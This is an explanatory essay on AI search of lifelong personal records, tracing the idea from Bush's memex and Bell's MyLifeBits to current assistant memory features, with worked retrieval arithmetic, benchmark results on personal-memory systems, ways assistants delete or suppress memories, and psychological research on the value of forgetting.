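# AI search of lifelong personal records and the value of forgetting

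## What is a lifetime personal archive, and what does AI add to it?

A personal archive is the collection of digital records a person builds up over a lifetime: messages, photos, documents, location data, recordings and, more recently, chats with AI assistants. People who came online in the 1990s may now have thirty years of records, scattered across phones, old laptops and the servers of a dozen companies. An AI assistant with access to such an archive can answer questions from it in ordinary language, and can also bring up the past unprompted. Until now, people have lost track of most of what they said, wrote and saw, and that loss has shaped their friendships, their quarrels and their sense of who they are. Psychologists, lawyers and engineers all have reason to ask what changes when people no longer lose track of these things.

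Diaries and photo albums are archives that people make on purpose. A diarist chooses what to write down each evening, and a parent filling an album leaves out the blurred pictures and usually the unhappy ones. Most digital archives grow as a by-product of doing other things. The blog post *I have a bad memory* (2026) describes how a phone logs location, a bank logs spending and a calendar logs meetings. For a weekend spent at home, when those records show little, the browser history adds detail, and a short database query lists every page visited.

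Nobody selects what goes into this kind of record, so it includes things a diarist would have left out, such as a message sent at two in the morning. It is also uneven, keeping every word of a quarrel by text message but only a line of map points from a long walk with a friend.

Lifelogging is the continuous, mostly automatic recording of one's own life, for instance with a wearable camera. For years it was a pursuit for enthusiasts. The columnist Mike Elgan argued in Computerworld's *Lifelogging is dying, right?* that most people already create enough data for a lifelog without trying. But they lacked a way to call up a particular memory on command.

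### From the memex to MyLifeBits

Vannevar Bush, who ran the United States government's wartime research office, made the same complaint about science in *As We May Think* (1945). The stock of knowledge kept growing, he wrote, and yet "even in its present bulk we can hardly consult it." He blamed indexing, which files a document in one place under one heading, whereas the mind moves from one thing to the next by association.

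His remedy was the memex, an imaginary desk with microfilm inside and screens on top, in which a person would store "all his books, records, and communications". Even at 5,000 pages a day, it would take hundreds of years to fill. The owner could link any two items with a keystroke and so build a chain of items, which Bush called a trail. In his example, a man studying why the Turkish bow beat the English longbow builds a trail through histories and textbooks on elasticity, and years later calls up the whole trail during a conversation. Bush noted that trails in the brain tend to fade if nobody follows them, and he thought it a plain improvement that trails in the memex would not. But he also expected the owner to regain "the privilege of forgetting" whatever he didn't need at hand, confident that he could find it again.

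Bush's memex held mostly purchased books, periodicals and newspapers, so it was more a scholar's library than the record of a life. Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, built an archive of his own life. In 1998 he set out to get rid of paper and began scanning everything he owned, even the logos on coffee mugs, a job that took an assistant several years. By early 2001 he had published a paper about it and thought he was finished. But he could do little with what he had saved, and as he recalled in Knies's interview *Total Recall*, it became clear that "the problem was a search problem."

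His colleagues Jim Gemmell and Roger Lueder therefore built a database for it, called MyLifeBits. New Scientist's *Download your life into this computer* quoted Bell asking readers to imagine "a Google-like search on your life". The system stored each web page he visited, his instant messages, his telephone calls and a log of his mouse and keyboard activity. From 2003 it also stored pictures from the SenseCam, a camera worn around the neck that takes photos automatically when the light changes or a warm body comes near.

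*MyLifeBits* (Gemmell, Bell and Lueder, 2006) reports that the archive held 245,371 items in 107.6 gigabytes in November 2005. About 1,300 videos took up more than half of that space. The text of 97,271 emails took up 0.3 gigabytes, so even then the written words of a working life needed almost no storage.

The team found things through side details. Suppose Bell wanted a document and remembered only that he had looked at it on a trip to Boston. He could pick the Boston entry from his location trail, list everything else from that day, and find the document among the results. Every extra kind of record added another possible way to find something, which is why the team wrote, "We never regret capturing; but we often regret not capturing more."

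### The case for total recall

Bell and Gemmell argued from this experience in their 2009 book *Total Recall*. Much of their argument is practical. In a talk titled *MyLifeBits*, Bell described giving a surgeon a decades-old sketch of his first heart bypass before another operation, which the surgeon was glad to have. Gemmell's son asked for a school essay from years back and had it within a minute. *A Digital Life*, their article in Scientific American, also mentions finding a photograph of a dead friend for an obituary. Bell and Gemmell gave most weight to the chance for ordinary people to leave their descendants the sort of detailed life story that only the rich and famous used to leave.

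Their more ambitious claim is about self-knowledge. Gemmell told Microsoft (2009) that when people objected that forgetting is healthy, he answered, "It's really a bug in human memory, not a feature." He gave the example of time spent with his daughter, which he remembers as rosier than it was. A record might make him think "I could have handled that better", and he might become a better father. Fairness is another argument for keeping records, since people tend to remember events in their own favour and a record gives the other person's words equal standing.

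These accounts come from the two people most invested in MyLifeBits, and neither had compared a life with such an archive to a life without one. When a hard drive failed and one of them lost four months of saved web pages, he felt it as "a severe emotional blow", and months later he was still searching for the missing pages. His reaction can be read as a sign of both how useful the archive had become and how quickly a person comes to rely on one.

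### Why Bell stopped

Bell told Elgan in CIO's *Lifelogging is dead (for now)* (2016) that he no longer wore the camera and that lifelogging "wasn't something that was bringing a lot of value to my life". He thought he had tried it too early, before storage, batteries and artificial intelligence were good enough. In the meantime, the terabytes of data were hard to manage and even harder to use. The smartphone had also arrived, and Bell regarded it as a working memex.

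The journalist Clive Thompson, quoted in The Technium, had visited earlier. He found the archive "hellishly difficult to search" and said its owner often got lost in it.

Bell's change of mind was much narrower than the headline suggested. He gave up laboriously capturing his experience but kept searching the records that pile up anyway. He told Business Insider, in *This Microsoft legend has a mind-blowing theory*, that he still kept and indexed all his email and could go back over conversations with colleagues from the 1980s. He was also wearing three fitness watches to check on his pacemaker. Soon after the book came out, he had already told Knies that he and Gemmell did not use the camera to record their daily activities and did not really advocate doing so.

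He also did not say that remembering too much had harmed him. He complained about the effort and the small benefit, so his change of mind is weak evidence for the value of forgetting. It is better evidence of how much effort an archive took before AI, though he was only one engineer, with an assistant, a research team and, by 2016, a stake in a company that gathers people's social media data for them.

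### What AI changes

For most of the digital era, people could in effect forget a record without deleting it, because old records were hard to find. An email from 2009 might still be on a server, but to find it, its owner had to remember that it existed and then guess a word in it.

A question in plain language removes both requirements. Suppose a woman asks her assistant when her father's memory began to fail. The assistant can find messages in which he told the same story twice or missed a lunch, even if none of them includes the word "memory". By comparing these with calendar entries and a doctor's letter, it can conclude that the trouble began in the spring of 2021, two years before the family spoke of it. A conventional search would have found some of the same messages for somebody who knew what to look for, but it would not have given a date, because nobody ever wrote one down. The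 assistant's date is an inference and may be wrong.

Bell and Gemmell partly anticipated this. They wrote in Scientific American that most people do not want to be the librarians of their own archives and that "we want the computer to be the librarian!" An AI assistant does more than a librarian, because it reads the records as well as finding them, and often the user sees only its report.

Commercial assistants have moved towards this through assistant memory, which is information about a user that the assistant keeps outside the model and reads back in later conversations. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past chats. TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces the post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change and said it pointed towards "ai systems that get to know you over your life".

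A month later Altman went further in a talk to start-up founders, which Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025) gives in full. He said the ideal would be a small model able to reason over "a trillion tokens of context" containing the user's whole life. Context is the material a model can process while producing an answer, and a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Altman wanted the context to include every conversation a person has ever had, every book and email they have read, and everything they have looked at, with new material added throughout their life. Spread over eighty years, a trillion tokens comes to about 34 million a day. That is far more words than anyone reads or hears, which leaves ample room for pictures and sound. The scale is similar in spirit to Bush's 5,000 pages a day, but in Altman's version a machine would do the reading.

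Altman added that "We can't get there today", and he was describing an ideal to investors and founders, not a product. But the direction is clear enough, and other companies share it. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces the sales language from February 2024, when OpenAI said memory "saves you from having to repeat information", to the spring of 2025, when Microsoft's head of AI promised that Copilot would remember "who you are". It also examines a tool Google introduced in March 2026 to move memories from other assistants into its own, Gemini. The demonstration showed a block of text, headed as a log and described as "a durable synthesis" of one user, that software had assembled from remarks across months of chats. An archive of this sort contains conclusions about its owner as well as the owner's own words.

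### Keeping and finding, asking and not asking, mine and yours

Arguments about digital memory often confuse keeping a record with being able to find it. *Save Everything* (Tan, Berry and colleagues, 2007), a chapter that Bell and Gemmell helped to write, proposed storing everything and putting the effort into organising and retrieval, so that nobody has to decide what to keep. This is tempting once storage is cheap, and it turns every question about forgetting into a question about what can be found. The distinction between keeping and finding leads to two remedies. Deletion removes a record and everything derived from it, while suppression leaves the record in place but makes it less likely that anyone will retrieve or mention it.

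It also matters whether the person or the software starts the exchange. In asked retrieval, the software finds something the person has requested from the archive. In unasked resurfacing, it shows or mentions something from the past without a request. MyLifeBits began as a tool for asked retrieval, but its most popular use was unasked resurfacing. Gemmell and colleagues admitted that the collection had grown so large that its owner could not remember most of what was in it and would never search for it. So they wrote a screensaver that displayed photos and video clips at random. Before that, they had almost never watched the videos. Afterwards, children in the family room competed to say something interesting about whatever came up next. Tan and colleagues likewise thought that people would sometimes prefer the system to choose, because they often enjoy reminiscing by chance. Both teams were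 thinking of material that its owners were happy to see again.

AI assistants blur the line between retrieving personal details on request and bringing them up unasked. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup" without saying what the setup is or asking ChatGPT to look it up, and ChatGPT fills in the camera from earlier chats. Few people would mind being reminded of a camera, but the same mechanism could bring up a diagnosis or a former husband.

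A personal archive is also a record of other people, who wrote half of the messages and appear in most of the photographs. Bell said in his talk that the SenseCam was handy at meetings because everyone wore a name tag, and joked that he would not ask anyone to sign a waiver. Altman told the founders that for young users ChatGPT has "the full context on every person in their life". He meant this as praise for the memory feature, and it was an impression, not a measurement. Those people had mostly confided in a friend, and had no say in what the friend's assistant would store or infer about them.

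### Is forgetting a fault?

Others disagree with Gemmell's description of forgetting as a "bug" and consider it necessary. The memory scientist Yadin Dudai reviewed *Total Recall* together with *Delete*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's book in praise of forgetting, and sided firmly with *Delete*. In the passage that Experientia's *Memory and forgetting in the digital age* reprints, Dudai calls forgetting "at least as important as remembering". Without it, he argues, people could not generalise from particular cases, live properly in the present or make a meaningful story out of their lives, and traumas would not ease. Judging by Publishers Weekly's review of *Forgetting*, the neurologist Scott Small similarly believes that thinking well requires "forgetting in balance with memory".

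Dudai's main example is Solomon Shereshevsky, a patient of the psychologist A. R. Luria. Shereshevsky's memories would not fade, and they made him miserable. More recent writers cite Jill Price, who has highly superior autobiographical memory, a rare ability to recall the events of most days of one's life. Publishers Weekly's review of *Memory Lane* describes her as overwhelmed by irrelevant recollections. Both cases involve brains that could not forget, whereas an archive's owner still forgets at the usual rate and keeps the record outside the brain.

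Defenders of total recall can build on that. Bell liked to describe his biological memory as a web address pointing to the fuller version on his computer. On this view, the mind keeps the gist and is free to generalise and heal, while an external record stores the details until they are needed. Bush imagined the same arrangement for the owner of his memex, who could forget details and look them up later.

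This works only if the details stay in the archive until someone looks for them. A screensaver displays them unprompted, and an assistant that reads through a person's past before answering a question about dinner retrieves them unprompted too. Even an archive nobody opens may change how people behave if everyone in the house knows it could settle last year's argument. How far the critics' case about people with exceptional memories applies to ordinary people with very good search therefore depends on how memory works, what the software does, and how people treat each other when the evidence is always available.

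## How does an assistant store, find and discard a person's past?

Altman's ideal was a model that reads a whole life at once. Today's assistants read only a small part of a user's records for each answer, because the rest does not fit. Gemini 3, the Google model behind a feature called Personal Intelligence, has a context window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Venkatachary writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* (2026) that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this limit "by orders of magnitude". Software therefore has to pick a few pages of the archive for the model to read before it answers. Records the software leaves out have no effect on the answer, just as if the user had deleted them.

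Google calls its method "context packing". Suppose a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini searches the user's email for the hotel booking and flight times, then looks for past restaurant reservations and saved places that suggest what the user likes. It can also draw on photos, earlier chats, search queries and YouTube history, if the user has connected those apps. The system condenses the useful parts into what Venkatachary calls the model's working memory, which Gemini uses to write its recommendations.

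### From a mailbox to an answer

The individual steps are easier to follow in a research system. For *According to Me*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 11,000 real emails, photos and videos spanning about four years, and wrote more than a thousand questions about them. By their count, even this modest archive contains 2.25 million tokens, twice what Gemini 3 can take in. Their test, ATM-Bench, comes with a compact notation that can describe most current systems.

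Taking in the records is the first line of it:

*M* = *P*(*D*)

Processing *P* turns the raw data *D* into a set of memory items *M*. A photo has no words to search, so a small AI model describes it. The model can write a sentence, such as one saying that the owner was watching ice hockey at Scotiabank Arena on the afternoon of 1 January 2020, or fill in a form with separate fields for the time, the place, the things in the picture and any visible text. Both versions hold the same information, but using the form instead of the sentence in an otherwise identical system raised the score on ATM-Bench from 42.0 to 51.0 out of 100.

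Many systems then summarise what they have taken in. *LightMem-Ego* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for phones and smart glasses that cuts a stream of video and sound into short events and moves the stable ones into a long-term store. One part of the store holds episodes, and the rest holds general statements about the wearer's routines, preferences and relationships. Summaries save space and reading time but lose information. If a woman writes her brother four hundred angry words about an unpaid loan and apologises for her tone in the last line, the summary "sister is angry about the loan" drops the apology, and every later step may then work from that summary.

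Next comes retrieval:

*E* = *R*(*q*, *M*)

The retriever *R* takes the question *q* and returns *E*, a small set of memory items to use as evidence. It usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model assigns to a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "You still haven't paid me back" and "the outstanding loan" share no words, but their embeddings are similar.

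The software computes an embedding for every memory item in advance. When a question arrives, it computes one for the question too, multiplies the two lists together number by number, and adds up the results. This sum is the inner product, and a higher one means a closer match. Mei and colleagues write the whole operation as

*E* = TopK ⟨φ(*q*), φ(*m*)⟩

where φ (phi) stands for the embedding, *m* is any memory item, and TopK means "keep the *k* items with the highest scores". Their systems kept ten.

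Then the model answers:

*â* = *A*(*q*, *E*)

The answering model *A* receives the question and the evidence, and nothing else from the archive. In ATM-Bench, its instructions are to use only that evidence and to reply "Unknown" if it is insufficient. Some systems let the model reword the question and search again when the first results seem insufficient. In these tests, the extra searching helped a little on ordinary questions but made no real difference on hard ones.

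### What has my sister said about money?

Suppose a man asks his assistant that question, and there are two emails it might retrieve. In the first, from 2014, his sister accuses him of dodging a debt after their father's funeral. In the second, from six months ago, she suggests they share a holiday cottage and tells him not to worry about the deposit.

The numbers in a real embedding have no obvious meaning. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, this simplified example uses only three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns his sister, money and anything else, in that order. The question is (0.6, 0.8, 0.0), the 2014 email is (0.5, 0.7, 0.5) and the recent email is (0.7, 0.5, 0.5).

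For the 2014 email, the inner product is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.0 × 0.5 = 0.86. For the recent email, it is 0.42 + 0.40 + 0.00 = 0.82. The old email scores slightly higher because more of it is about money. The score doesn't depend on when she wrote an email or whether she still means it.

Designers have long tried to correct for this. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 project that filled a small simulated town with AI characters, ranked each character's memories by recency, importance and relevance, as Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues recount in *TEPA* (2026). A simple score adds the three values. Relevance is the similarity just calculated. Recency could start at 1 on the day of writing and halve every two years, which would give the recent email 0.84 and the 2014 email 0.02. A model could rate each event's importance between 0 and 1, so a family rupture might get 1.0 and a holiday deposit 0.2.

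| Scoring rule | 2014 email | Recent email | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 0.86 | 0.82 | 2014 |
| Similarity + recency | 0.88 | 1.66 | Recent |
| Similarity + recency + importance | 1.88 | 1.86 | 2014 |

Recency puts the friendly email far ahead, and the email would still rank slightly higher if recency had a twentieth of this weight. Adding importance moves the quarrel back up. These numbers are invented, but someone at a software company has to choose real ones, and the user will probably never hear about those choices.

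A strong recency term can also hide an old email that the man needs. If his sister wrote yesterday about a train time, that email would score 1.30 on the second rule, despite a similarity of only 0.3, and easily beat the 2014 email, even if he wanted to know what they agreed about the loan. And if the software counts age from the last time it retrieved an email, each search that brings up the quarrel resets its age to zero.

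How much the order matters depends on *k*. If *k* is ten, the search will probably return both emails, and the model can report that she was angry in 2014 and is relaxed now. But people write most about money when they are arguing about it. If the quarrel produced thirty emails in a month, they could take all ten places, and the assistant's account of his sister would come entirely from the worst month of their relationship, even though every email it quoted was genuine.

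### How well do these systems find things?

A plain retrieval system with form-style memories got the best overall score in the main comparison on ATM-Bench, the 51.0 already mentioned. A stronger embedding model and a second model that re-ranked the results together raised it to 55.8. Mei and colleagues also set 25 harder questions, which needed about six pieces of evidence each, and no system reached 20 on them. When they gave the same answering model exactly the right evidence, its scores rose to 77.8 on the full set and 47.3 on the hard one. So a little over half of the marks lost by the system that scored 51.0 came from failing to find the evidence, and the rest came from misreading it. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried on the hard questions, scored 74.7 on them when given the right evidence.

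These models date from 2025, and newer ones would very likely do better. Twenty-five questions is also a small sample. But even a better model cannot use an email that the search does not return, and on the hard questions the top ten results contained only 38% of the evidence needed.

People wrote the questions by hand because AI models had proposed ones that nobody would ask, such as how many days passed between booking a hotel and arriving. Most searches start from something the owner partly remembers. A person is more likely to remember photographing a deer on a hike and want to know where that was.

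Even when retrieval was perfect, GPT-5 sometimes relied on outdated or incorrect records. One question asked how much the owner had paid for hotels on a trip to Portugal. GPT-5 received both the original booking confirmation and the later invoice, but it added up the outdated figures and answered €853.26 instead of €842.97. In another case, one of two photos of the same dinner had the wrong location data, and GPT-5 named a kebab shop instead of the restaurant.

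Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, tested a setting closer to lifelogging, in which a microphone stays on all day. They had little real audio, so they used AI models to write the conversations. One set covers a week and is based on summaries of real first-person video, while the other covers a year in the life of an invented person. Their benchmark, LifeDialBench, has about 3,500 questions, and each system must answer using only what it has received up to that moment. Earlier tests often let a system index everything first, so later events could leak into its answers.

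They compared four memory systems. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the answering model, the percentages of correct answers for the simulated year were as follows:

| System | What it keeps | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | Full text | 73.6 | 38.5 |
| A-Mem | Full text plus tags and links | 72.0 | 37.4 |
| MemOS | Summaries, about 62% of the original length | 64.0 | 26.2 |
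| Mem0 | Short statements of fact, about 35% of the original length | 61.0 | 10.7 |

With a second model, A-Mem overtook plain retrieval on the open questions, so extra structure can help. Discarding the original text hurt performance with both models, and the system that discarded the most did worst. This supports Bell and Gemmell's instinct to keep everything, at least for answering factual questions.

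All four systems were weakest on questions about time. On the multiple-choice questions about the simulated year, plain retrieval got 92% right when the question concerned a detail of an event, but only 57% when it asked when something happened, where guessing would have got 25%. Zheng and colleagues call temporal retrieval a universal bottleneck. The sister example suggests one reason, which is that a date adds very little to the meaning an embedding captures. The software also can't use a phrase like "before Dad got ill" as a date until it has worked out when he got ill.

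Accuracy also fell from one quarter of the simulated year to the next, as the store grew and the records relevant to each question had to be found among more others. It fell fastest for plain retrieval, which had started highest. The test covered only one year, while many personal archives cover decades.

LightMem-Ego, the system for phones and glasses, has had a much smaller trial. Chen and colleagues asked it 27 questions about 46 minutes of everyday video, and human judges accepted 15 of the answers. It got seven out of nine right when summarising events, but only three out of nine when recalling conversations. The researchers offer this as a demonstration, and nine questions per task are too few to show much. But people who ask an assistant to resolve an argument will mostly want to know who said what, and so far that looks like one of the harder tasks.

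All of this evidence comes from unusually mild material. For ATM-Bench, two AI models screened every photo and video, and the researchers dropped whatever either model flagged as sensitive or private. Another model rewrote each email in five sentences or fewer, without names or private details. The LifeDialBench conversations are synthetic. The scores are therefore decent evidence of how well assistants handle records like hotel bills and restaurant names, but poor evidence of how well they would handle bitter emails between relatives.

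### The mistakes Google lists

Venkatachary gives an unusually frank list of errors in Personal Intelligence, with examples but no error rates. Several arise because a record shows what happened in an account, not what the person wanted. The model may find a receipt for heavy metal tickets and suggest more concerts, even though the user bought the tickets for a brother's birthday. It may recommend the sequel to a novel that the user returned the next day. When a family shares a YouTube account, the model is likely to attribute one member's tastes to another.

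Gemini can also get relationships wrong, mistaking a mother for a grandmother or labeling a sibling as a friend. The man with the question about money needs the software to get this right, since his sister is unlikely to mention in her emails that she is his sister.

The model also mixes up timelines. In Google's example, it treats an upcoming deadline for a graduate programme as past. It can miss a divorce or a death. Retrieval may be incomplete, so a summary of last month covers only a fraction of it. Google uses the term "tunnel vision" for the opposite fault, in which the model relies too heavily on one true fact. For example, a user who likes coffee shops asks for an itinerary for Australia and gets one full of coffee shops.

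Corrections do not always have a lasting effect. A user tells Gemini, "I don't usually eat steak," and a week later it suggests a steakhouse. Unless the system treats a correction specially, the correction is one more item in the archive, and years of restaurant receipts can outweigh it whenever dinner comes up.

### Four ways to forget

The system has to forget something for the correction to reliably override the old record. It can delete that record, let it expire after a set time, replace the outdated fact, or suppress it. These methods differ a good deal in what remains afterwards.

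Deletion is in principle the most thorough method, but it is hard to remove everything the software has derived from a record. One email may have produced an embedding, a line in a summary and a general statement in the user's profile. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a claim in a profile may stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone, and says it is still an open question how reliably systems pass deletions along.

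Two tests from October 2026 suggest that current systems do this badly. *MemCut* (2026) used 456 invented secrets, each with related remarks elsewhere in the user's conversations. Deleting the message that disclosed a secret made the memory system much less likely to reveal it. But when the researchers gave the surviving messages directly to the answering model, it could often infer the secret. Even after an AI model chose ten more messages to delete from twenty likely candidates, the secret was still recoverable in 39% to 76% of cases, depending on the set-up. Similarly, if a man deleted his sister's 2014 email, a friend's message asking whether he and his sister had made up yet could still reveal that they had fallen out.

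*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested what happens when a user tells an assistant to forget something. No memory system carried out more than 1.5% of the requests from start to finish, and most carried out none. Three of the systems retained over 87% of what they should have remembered but scored below 25% on forgetting. Another, LangMem, forgot more when paired with one of the models, but it also lost most of what it should have kept. The most balanced results with that model came from using no separate memory and letting the model read the whole conversation, including the request to forget. This works only while the conversation fits in the context window, and it doesn't delete the information.

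Expiry deletes records on a schedule. For always-on microphones, Zheng and colleagues suggest that raw recordings could be deleted on a rolling basis within 24 hours. Nobody has to remember to delete anything or decide what to keep, but a wedding speech is deleted as promptly as a shopping list. Their proposal also keeps transcripts and embeddings in encrypted storage on the device, so a rule that covered only the audio would leave the words stored. Agent systems often use looser rules, and *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists fading with age and cut-offs for low importance as common ones. Such a rule may delete a memory or only make it harder to retrieve.

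Replacement suits facts that change, such as an address or a diet. The simplest form overwrites the old value with the new one, which can destroy information the user still needs. Zheng and colleagues looked at questions that Mem0 answered correctly during the simulated year but got wrong after processing the whole year. Letting it retrieve a hundred items instead of twenty recovered only 35% of those answers, and the researchers think later updates had probably overwritten much of the rest. Another form keeps the old version, marks it as out of date and leaves it out of ordinary searches, so the user can still ask where he lived in 2014.

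Suppression can be gradual. ScrapMem, a system described in the survey of graph-based memory, slowly lowers the resolution of older pages in a digital scrapbook, so that they lose detail much as old memories do. Most people will use a simpler form of suppression, by pressing a button.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company's help page, describes one labelled "Don't mention this again". Selecting it reduces future references to a piece of information. It leaves the original chat, file or email in place. Other controls also remove less than a user might assume:

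| What the user does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Some or all future mentions | The original source |
| Deletes a chat | The chat | Any separate saved memory that came from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | The memory, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Mentions of the same thing in past chats |
| Turns off the use of chat history | What ChatGPT had drawn from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
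| Disconnects an app such as Gmail | ChatGPT's future access to it | Past conversations that used its content |

To remove a fact completely from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where the fact first appeared, then check the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The summary leaves out some details that ChatGPT can draw on. Turning memory off does not delete the chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory on again.

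None of this is hidden, and suppression is often what people want. Someone who does not want to hear about a former partner now may still want to read the old messages later, and suppression can be reversed. It is unsuitable for a person who fears that someone else will search the archive, or who is relying on a legal right to erasure. Problems arise when a user who wants deletion presses a button for suppression and reasonably concludes from the assistant's silence that the record is gone.

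### When keeping more makes answers worse

The MyLifeBits team wrote that they never regretted capturing anything. Researchers working on AI agents have mostly shared that attitude. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that the field focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it. They argue that this is risky because a summary from months ago can override newer evidence just because it matches the question better.

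Zhou and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. In their main test, a simulated agent works through 160 tasks and learns which tool succeeds at each type. Partway through, the right tool changes without notice. One version of the agent has append-only memory, which keeps every past observation available for retrieval. This version did well while conditions were stable, but after a full reversal it succeeded 21.0% of the time, against 30.9% for a version with no memory. A third version, which stopped using a memory once new evidence contradicted it, succeeded 95.0% of the time. The researchers repeated the test 50 times, and got nearly the same figures when the agent worked on real files.

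They also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good:

ξη > *b*

Here ξ (xi) is the chance that the system retrieves an outdated item, η (eta) is the chance that the agent then follows it, and *b* is the benefit from retrieved evidence that is still correct. Suppose an assistant retrieves an outdated fact for half of the questions on some subject and relies on it in 40% of those cases. Then outdated facts make 20% of its answers wrong. Unless its up-to-date memories improve more than 20% of the answers, the user would be better off with an assistant that remembered nothing.

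The gap was widest for personal preferences. When users' tastes had reversed, assistants with append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those with no memory. Even the best repaired system did no better over the whole test than having no memory, presumably because the current session already contained the necessary information. An assistant may therefore gain little from storing preferences that people restate often, and may do much worse if it keeps them after they change.

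The agents in the reversal and preference tests were fixed programs, so the tests isolate the effect of memory but don't show whether a good language model would notice the dates and discount the older item. Zhou and colleagues did use a real language model in a separate test of updated facts. Append-only memory got 58.3% right, while a system that used only the latest version of each fact got 89.0%. The problem therefore persists with a language model, though this test had no memory-free version for comparison.

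The harm came from having old and new versions of a memory equally available. Suppressing the old version or carefully replacing it is enough to prevent that, so the finding is not an argument for deletion. Zhou and colleagues' system keeps withdrawn memories in a separate archive, where a person can inspect them and the system can restore them if conditions change back. Mei and colleagues also found little benefit from retrieving more items in ATM-Bench. Scores barely changed as the number of items varied from two to twenty, and they dipped slightly at the upper end, probably because weakly related items interfered.

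To replace an old record, the software must recognise that a new one concerns the same thing. This is easy for a diet or an address, but a sister's attitude to money isn't a single field that can be updated. Her recent email doesn't contradict the one from 2014, since she may well have been angry then and be generous now. It only makes the older email a worse guide to what she is like, and no rule about conflicting facts will detect that.

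A more flexible approach is to have a model reconsider old records. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) calls this "dreaming" and describes it as a way for the company's Claude models to organise their memories and correct mistakes. The difficulty, according to the report, is that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. A summary on the Korean PyTorch software forum, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), relays several of the report's results. Unverified guesses and old records interfered with later work. On 25 questions about company documents, a model with both search and a wiki (a set of linked pages organised by topic) met 61% of the marking criteria, compared with 53% for search alone. On a task where finding one document was usually enough, the wiki brought no clear benefit, and building it took extra computing.

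That is a modest gain on a small test. It conflicts less with the LifeDialBench results than it might seem to, because the wiki was added to the original documents and did not replace them. Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (2026) that Anthropic set two models to play the video game Pokémon Red. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. This is weaker evidence than the wiki result, because the models were different and the better player may simply have been better at the game.

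Illingworth's own experience is closer to what an ordinary user might meet. In 2025 he told an AI research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in his field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, and the tool kept filtering it out for months. He got no error message and noticed only because colleagues kept sending him papers that the tool should have found. The man who asks about his sister has no colleagues to reveal what the assistant missed, and if it answers from the 2014 emails alone, the answer will look complete.

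## What does forgetting do for the human mind?

An assistant that describes a sister based on emails from her worst month has plenty of records but selects the wrong ones. People also store far more than they can recall at once, and they do much of their selecting by forgetting. Adaptive forgetting is the view that losing access to some memories helps a person think, feel and act well. Psychologists who hold this view propose quite different benefits, and the evidence for each is uneven in quality. An archive would threaten some of these benefits more than others.

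### Memory as a forecast of need

People complain that memory is badly designed. In 1991 two psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, John Anderson and Lael Schooler, replied that any system in charge of a huge store must sometimes fail to find things, because looking through everything costs too much. As Anderson and Schooler argued in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, the best such a system can do is keep the items its owner will probably need within easy reach. Suppose *p* is the chance that a person needs a particular memory now, *G* is the gain from finding it, and *C* is the cost of considering it. The search should start with the likeliest memories and stop when

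*C* > *pG*

A memory with one chance in a thousand of being useful is worth considering only if its benefit, if it proved useful, would be at least a thousand times the effort of finding it.

To measure how *p* changes, they used three records of demands on people's memories: the words in 730 days of New York Times headlines, the words adults said to young children, and the senders of the email Anderson received between March 1985 and December 1989. These stood in for the ideal method, which would have been to follow people around and note every such demand. A reader who sees a headline about Qaddafi has to recall who he is, just as Anderson had to recall what he knew about a colleague who emailed him. They then compared how long it had been since each word or sender last appeared with how often it appeared next.

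The odds of need fell as a power function of the gap:

odds of need = *A* × *T*<sup>−*b*</sup>

*T* is the time since the last appearance, *A* is a constant, and *b* sets how steeply the odds fall. If *b* is 0.5, a gap a hundred times longer cuts the odds tenfold, because the square root of 100 is 10. The measured values were higher, at 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email, so a gap a hundred times longer cut the odds by a factor of 29 to 46. On the email curve, the chance that somebody would write today fell from about one in four if they had written yesterday to about one in 140 if they had been silent for a hundred days.

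Some of that steepness arises because things that came up recently also tend to come up often. When Anderson and Schooler looked only at items that had appeared exactly twice, they got six values ranging from 0.20 to 1.03, four of them below 0.5.

A power function drops fast at first and then very slowly. With an exponent of 0.5, the odds halve between day 1 and day 4, halve again by day 16, and are down to an eighth of their day 1 value by day 64. An exponential curve loses the same fraction in each equal period, so if it also halved between day 1 and day 4, it would have about one two-millionth left by day 64. The invented exponential recency score for the sister's emails gave the 2014 quarrel about a fortieth of the weight of her recent message. A power function with an exponent of 0.5 would give it about a fifth. An assistant that forgot in this way would give the quarrel less weight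 over time but could still find it.

Human forgetting has a similar shape. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when relearning them after 20 minutes to 31 days. His results fit a power function well but not an exponential. But the exponent was only 0.126, so a delay a hundred times longer still left 56% of the saving. The theory predicts the curve's shape but not its steepness, so a wider range of results would fit it.

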